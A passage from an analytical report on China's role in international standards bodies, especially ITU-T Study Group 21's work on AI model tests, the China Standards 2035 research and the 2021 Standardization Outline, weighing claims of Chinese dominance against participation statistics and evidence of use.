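CAICT took part in 217 contributions to ITU-T in 2025, including 63 to Study Group 21. Among Chinese organisations in that group, only China Telecom (105) and the government (88) had more. These figures come from the Japanese survey, which counts a joint contribution once for each organisation that signs it, so CAICT's total includes documents it signed with others.

Chinese participants dominate Study Group 21. China took part in 321 contributions in 2025, compared with 75 for South Korea, 51 for Japan and 17 for the United States. In December, 451 of its 581 editors (78%) were Chinese. Several people often edit one Recommendation, so the figure reflects who does the drafting rather than each country's share of the finished standards.

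The leadership is more mixed. Noah Luo of Huawei chairs the study group, but the working party that oversees Q5/21 has co-chairs from Nokia in the United States and from China Telecom.

Q5/21 had 58 work items at the end of 2025, about a fifth of Study Group 21's total. It received 99 contributions that year from only seven countries, but no other Question in the group received contributions from more. The Question on video surveillance and other visual systems received them from three. The working party meeting that consented to F.748.74 had 55 participants from nine countries, 41 of them online.

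With so few countries involved, agreement can mean that the interested parties were satisfied and nobody else examined the draft. An American or European model developer with a better test might never have seen it. That is partly those developers' own choice, since ITU-T is open to them. But a buyer can't infer from an ITU number on a test that the world's main AI laboratories have agreed to it.

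In July 2026 the study group abandoned five drafts from Q5/21, including one on AI-generated text and another on training large language models across many processors, according to ITU (2026). The Japanese survey counted 25 work items in Study Group 21 that had gone 18 months without progress, 9% of the total. It treats a long list of stalled items as a sign that a group lacks a strategic plan. By that measure, Study Group 21 does better than the groups for tariffs (32%) and service quality (20%).

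### Other study groups and SC 42

Several other study groups work on AI. Study Group 5 covers the environment, including computing's energy use, and has a glossary on AI and environmental efficiency. It took on 36 new work items of all kinds at its meeting in October and November 2025, according to ITU's *Highlights of SG5 meeting results* (2025). Study Group 13 works on networks and cloud computing. South Korea's Kyung Hee University leads one of its drafts, on cloud platforms for machine learning.

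Study Group 17 handles AI security, and China faces much stronger competition there. In 2025, China took part in 169 of the group's contributions and South Korea in 148, most of which came from the Korean government.

In July 2025 Study Group 13 set up a team to examine possible duplication between its cloud work and Study Group 21's. The team's two leaders come from China Unicom and China Mobile, according to ITU's *SG13*. Companies that contribute to both groups are well placed to spot duplicate work, but they may also have helped create some of it.

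Overlap with SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, is harder to settle because ITU-T has no authority over SC 42. The organisations can share a standard, however. Study Group 21 and an ISO/IEC committee publish a common text for JPEG AI, a method of compressing images, under both an ITU-T number and an ISO/IEC number. F.748.44 and F.748.77 are not shared in this way.

For its newer tests, Study Group 21 mostly just informs SC 42. When it accepted the proposal on response speed in October 2025, it sent SC 42 and Study Group 13 a notice "for information", with no deadline for a reply (ITU, *LS on new work item F.PEM-LLM*, 2025). A notice gives SC 42 the chance to object or offer joint work, but either side can still write a rival test. If both go ahead, a developer may have to run two sets of tests to satisfy customers who cite different standards.

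### Tests that age, and evidence of use

Models change a good deal in 28 months, which is how long F.748.77 took. A general procedure can stay usable because testers can supply new questions each time, but a list of abilities dates more quickly. F.748.44's six headings don't include using software tools or carrying out a long task without help, which AI agents now do routinely.

Q5/21 has a separate text on evaluating agents, F.748.46, which the study group agreed in January 2025. It is now planning a fuller benchmark, with Baidu and China Mobile as supporting members. ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents* (2026) gives a target date of January 2028. Two of the five editors are from CAICT and the other three are from another Chinese institute, NGAI. When the working party started the project in May 2026, it notified Study Group 20, which deals with connected devices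 and smart cities, but not SC 42.

An agent benchmark that arrives in 2028 will have to be flexible to be of much use, because tasks the editors specify now may be trivial for the best agents by then. The editors could instead define only how to build and report a test. That text should last longer, but two testers who both follow it could get results that can't be compared.

Approval is also weak evidence that anyone uses a standard. ITU collects reports from members that use its standards, and one in a 2026 ITU document describes how China Mobile applied Recommendations on network slicing, a way of dividing one physical network into several virtual ones. By 2025 the company had used the technique for customers in more than 30 industries. This is the company's own account, but it identifies a user and a purpose. Nothing comparable is documented for F.748.44 or F.748.77. The clearest evidence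 of use would be a purchasing contract that required one of them, or a published test report detailed enough for others to repeat the test.

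## Judging China's standards strategy and the claims about China Standards 2035

China Standards 2035 was a research project to help the Chinese government write a standards strategy. It began on 1 March 2018 under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency that oversees national standards. SESEC (2019) reports that the Chinese Academy of Engineering ran the main research and that the project gathered the views of officials, companies and institutes at seminars and conferences. The research covered the goals of a national strategy, how China organises and evaluates its standards, how standards could support economic development, and how civilian and military standards could fit together. The researchers expected to reach conclusions by the end of January 2020, with an overall report to follow.

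In its work plan for 2020, *2020年全国标准化工作要点*, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) then set up a team to draft a national strategy and told it to draw fully on the project's results. By April, foreign media were reporting on the project. According to China Policy's *China Standards 2035 stresses market-driven standards*, foreign observers widely expected a document comparable to Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015.

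The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Standardization Development Outline on 10 October 2021. The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document* (2022) calls it the first official document to detail China's ambitions for standards in the coming decade. The Outline was therefore the plan in force, and people who cite "China Standards 2035" as a plan are citing some of the research behind the Outline.

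In *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) report that the research project continued earlier reforms that gave industry more say. Ministries and local standards bureaus fought its policy recommendations because they stood to lose power.

### The Outline's targets and later plans

The Outline set four numerical targets for 2025, according to the Chinese text on the website of China CDC:

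- At least half of state research projects on key common technologies and their applications should yield results that can go into standards.
- A national standard should take less than 18 months on average.
- China should have at least 50 "innovation bases" for technical standards.
- China should convert at least 85% of international standards into Chinese ones.

Foreign readers have sometimes misunderstood the last target. Sheehan and colleagues describe it as aligning 85% of China's domestic standards with international ones, but the Chinese text refers to the share of international standards that China adopts. On either reading, the target measures China's use of international standards, and China could meet it without getting any of its own standards accepted abroad. Sheehan and colleagues also warn that officials can easily manipulate the figure because they decide what counts as alignment.

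The goals for 2035 are general. The *National Standardization Development Outline*, in CSET's English translation, describes a "market-driven and government-guided" system that relies mainly on companies. It lists AI, quantum information and biotechnology as fields for standards research. According to the US International Trade Administration, the Outline also calls for subsidies, particularly for work on emerging technologies.

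Later plans are more specific about technology. A five-year plan for national standards expanded on the Outline for the period up to 2025. In 2024 MIIT and three other agencies set a target of taking part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. MIIT also promises continuous 6G trials and standards work up to 2030, according to Yan's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). In November 2026 MIIT and two other agencies issued a plan to redesign networks around AI, with 5G-Advanced and 6G among its priorities, as ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026) reports.

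### The case for alarm

In 2021 an article in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, called standards China's "weapon to eventually displace the West" in technology. It argued that China wanted to control how others use strategic technologies, and might also build its own bloc by exporting standards to countries where it invests. In 2025 Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, gave a more measured warning that China is trying to reshape the existing system from within, and that Europe risks falling behind because it gives standards too little priority.

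The claim that China is taking control of global standards requires four things to be true. The state has to direct Chinese companies, their participation has to bring influence, people have to use the resulting standards, and that use has to give China commercial or political power. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### How far the state directs its companies

The state organises China's standards work. MIIT represents China at ITU, and SAC does so at ISO and IEC. Clingendael says that central and regional governments reportedly pay companies yearly rewards for leading the development of standards.

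Sheehan and colleagues mention reports of Chinese participants being forced to vote for Huawei's proposals, but say it is an open question how often this happens. Clingendael cites European and other practitioners who say that participants align their votes, although the rules forbid it. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't show that either practice is routine, and Lenovo's vote against Huawei's code in 2016 is a clear exception.

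Coordination is also normal in some of these organisations. At ISO and IEC, a national body represents each country and settles its position through "mirror committees" of domestic experts. China has about 870 of these committees, and the United States and European countries use them too. The system is meant to produce a united Chinese position at ISO, but the same unity would be a reason for suspicion in 3GPP, where members act in their own right.

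Sheehan and colleagues agree with Clingendael that giving companies a larger role does not mean the state is withdrawing, and this seems the most plausible reading. No ministry has enough engineers to write all the standards it wants, so it needs companies to write them. The state chooses priorities, pays for some of the work and can pressure companies, while the companies know much more about the technology and have their own products to sell. The fight over the research project's recommendations also shows that "the state" is several agencies with competing interests.

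### What the ITU-T counts measure

China's participation at ITU-T is very large. The survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives these totals for 2025, with rapporteurs and editors as of December:

| | All countries | China | China's share | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 4,033 | 1,891 | 47% | South Korea, 525 |
| Lead rapporteurs | 152 | 48 | 32% | South Korea, 23 |
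| Editors | 2,286 | 1,560 | 68% | South Korea, 239 |

The survey counts a joint contribution once for each country involved, so the country totals add up to 4,033, which is more than the number of documents. If members submitted 100 documents, with 40 from China alone, 20 from China and South Korea together, and 40 from other countries working alone, the country totals would add up to 120, and China's 60 would be half of that. But Chinese members would have worked on 60% of the documents and written only 40% without foreign partners. The 47% therefore understates how many documents had some Chinese involvement, and may overstate how many were purely Chinese.

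Joint signatures also inflate the totals for individual organisations. The ten most active Chinese organisations had 3,104 signatures, far more than China's 1,891 contributions. The power company State Grid signed 217 documents but submitted only ten alone. The three big state-owned carriers signed most often, led by China Telecom with 599 signatures and China Unicom with 474. Huawei had about 255, roughly as many as the Chinese government. A large part of China's presence at ITU-T comes from state-owned network operators, which buy equipment, rather than from the private companies that foreign commentators usually worry about.

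The figure for editors is the least reliable guide to influence. ITU-T had 1,273 work items at the end of 2025, far fewer than the number of editors. If one text has six Chinese editors and another has one German editor, China has 86% of the editors but only half of the texts. Lead rapporteurs are a better measure because they run the discussion, but the survey's figure also includes co-rapporteurs and acting rapporteurs.

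Contribution counts can also understate a country's influence. The United States submitted only 186 contributions, but 140 of them went to Study Group 15, which covers optical fibre and broadband. That group's Recommendations had nearly six million downloads between January 2018 and January 2026, and the survey treats downloads as a sign of influence on the market. One accepted American proposal there could matter more than a dozen on subjects that few companies follow. China submitted 460 contributions to the same group, so its activity isn't confined to subjects that other countries neglect. In the group for service quality, however, Germany submitted 36 contributions and China 16.

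The number of contributions also does not show how good they are. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, a post on the Council on Foreign Relations' blog, Wilson argues that Chinese subsidies reward the number of contributions and that some of the resulting submissions are not really standards proposals. Wilson worked for a US technology trade association, whose members have an interest in keeping standards bodies open to everyone. But Clingendael, which is much more worried about China, reports the same complaint from practitioners, who say the volume sometimes slows committees down.

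The position at ISO is more balanced. In March 2025 China took part in 778 technical committees, the most of the seven countries Clingendael compared. It ran the secretariats of 90, compared with 134 for Germany and 92 for the United States. Running a secretariat matters more than taking part in a committee because secretariats help set the agenda.

A better study of influence would take a sample of Recommendations, compare each contribution with the final wording, and record whose wording survived and what changed because of objections. It would then search for each Recommendation's number in laws, purchasing contracts and product specifications. This work is slow, which is probably why most of the debate relies on counts.

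### New IP and facial recognition

New IP, a proposal to redesign the protocols that carry data across the internet, is one of the two Chinese initiatives at ITU-T that have attracted the most attention. Huawei presented it in September 2019 with the support of Chinese state carriers and MIIT, arguing that the existing protocols would not cope with uses such as holographic calls. Critics replied that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, already maintains those protocols. They also feared that a design from an intergovernmental organisation would give states more control over what people do online. The United States and several European governments opposed the proposal, and ITU-T never adopted it.

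The failure of New IP is strong evidence that China cannot turn participation into control at will, since the proposal had the support of the ministry and some of ITU-T's most active members. But New IP was also unusually visible, and the drafts on testing AI models get far less scrutiny. China's influence is likely to be greatest where few others take part, and those standards may or may not matter later.

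The facial recognition proposals were closer to that quieter kind of work. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU-T standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. It added that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Human rights groups worried that the companies were writing surveillance specifications with little outside review. Unlike New IP, the subject stayed on ITU-T's agenda, in Study Group 21's thinly attended Question on visual surveillance.

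It is much harder to show that these standards spread surveillance. A city can buy Chinese cameras because they are cheap or because a Chinese bank lends it the money, without anyone consulting an ITU-T text. The standard would matter if a tender required it and so excluded other suppliers, or if a government used it to justify a system the public would otherwise have resisted.

### Whether people use the standards

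Wilson's main argument is that international standards are voluntary. Companies choose the ones that suit their products, so the Chinese government cannot trick the world's engineers into using bad ones. This is convincing for products that compete in open markets, but less so where a government is the buyer or regulator. World Trade Organization members must also, with some exceptions, base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, so a voluntary standard can become part of the law.

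Clingendael thinks developing countries are China's most likely route to influence over international standards. By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on standards cooperation with 52 nations and regions, and it translates its standards to make them easier to adopt. Clingendael expects countries that use Chinese standards to become dependent on them and then to support them in international bodies. Both steps are possible, especially in countries with few standards experts of their own, but the agreements alone do not show that either has happened. Showing that would require a regulation or tender that adopted a Chinese standard, and then a vote that resulted from it.

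The best recent claim that a Chinese-led standard is in use comes from Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute. He said in November 2026 that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality for AI published in 2024, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026) reports the statement. Fan did not name the EU bodies, and a technical reference need not be a legal requirement. If the claim is right, it is better evidence of influence than a count of contributions. It is also an example of ordinary success in ISO/IEC, where European experts could have objected to the standard.

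### Money and political power

Some standards do bring commercial benefits. Chinese telecommunications companies used to pay large sums to license foreign patents, and The Diplomat's 2021 article points out that Huawei now earns money from its own 5G patents. A procedure for testing AI models may involve no such patents, so China would have to benefit in another way, for example if foreign buyers began to require tests that Chinese laboratories were the first to offer.

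The article's political argument combines two conflicting aims. If China writes standards that the whole world uses, foreign companies can build to them too and compete with Chinese ones, including in China. If it creates a separate bloc with its own standards, it gives up some influence over everyone else's. Sheehan and colleagues note that China took the second approach in the 1990s and early 2000s, deliberately writing different standards to keep foreign products out. The 85% target favours common standards instead. China could combine the two approaches, with common standards in mobile networks and separate ones in sensitive fields, but that would be a more limited ambition than controlling global standards.

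Sheehan and colleagues see a risk for China itself in setting standards too early. Officials there use standards to force manufacturers to upgrade, and a premature standard can tie an industry to technology that soon becomes outdated, especially in AI.

### China's totals for 2026

Chinese officials have published several totals for AI standards this year, and news reports often conflate them. On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation, said that China was leading 78 international AI standards (Wang, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*). Of these, 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular industries, such as manufacturing and water supply. Sun named only two international bodies, ISO and IEC, so the total apparently leaves out CAICT's work at ITU-T.

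A country can also be "leading" a standard that is unfinished. One of the examples in Fu's report, on AI in running smart cities, had only just become a formal project, while the first part of another, on predictive maintenance in factories, had been published. Confusingly, Fu also gives a second figure of 78, which is the number of Chinese national standards that officials are having translated into 12 languages. The first 15 foreign-language versions of AI standards are out.

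MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin gave a separate figure in August, saying that China had formulated nearly 200 "key standards" for AI. Yan's report describes these as standards to steer China's own AI sector, so the figure is weak evidence of China's influence abroad.

Officials have also counted China's participants in SC 42, where it has 155 expert registrations, with some in every working group. ChinaTechNews reports that two Chinese specialists lead working groups there, or 40% of those posts. That implies only five posts, so a single change of leader could cut China's share to 20% or raise it to 60%.

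### Responses abroad

Sheehan and colleagues advised other governments in 2021 to identify specific abuses and deal with them, for instance through tighter voting rules and support for their own companies to attend. They thought excluding Chinese researchers would backfire. 3GPP's later limits on corporate votes and on leadership posts from one country resemble this approach and apply to everyone.

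The US government has been more confrontational. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies had influenced international work on AI by trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in international bodies to counter authoritarian influence.

The United States and Europe have also cooperated in ITU's elections, despite their disputes elsewhere. A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led ITU from 2015 to 2022. In November 2026 member states re-elected the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general and chose Seizo Onoe of Japan as standardization director. Candidates from Estonia and France won the posts leading the other two bureaus. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, sees the result as leaving democracies in control of ITU's leadership. China kept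 a place on the ITU Council, which oversees the budget, and on the board that interprets radio rules. The elections probably matter less to AI standards than Alexander suggests, since study groups settle the technical texts and Chinese members would remain the largest contingent under any director.

The elections took place in Doha at ITU's plenipotentiary conference, its highest decision-making meeting, which ended on 27 November. Governments there agreed to support the development of international AI standards, promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, and help developing countries build the necessary skills, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). The decision strengthens an existing mandate, since ITU-T's own assembly adopted a resolution on AI standards in New Delhi in 2024.

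The scope of that mandate is still in dispute. Before the conference, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed any expansion of ITU's work into areas that other internet organisations manage, the same objection that critics had made to New IP. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 countries present signed the conference's Final Acts. Only authorised users can read the provisional text, and ITU's public announcement does not explain how governments settled the proposals on internet governance.
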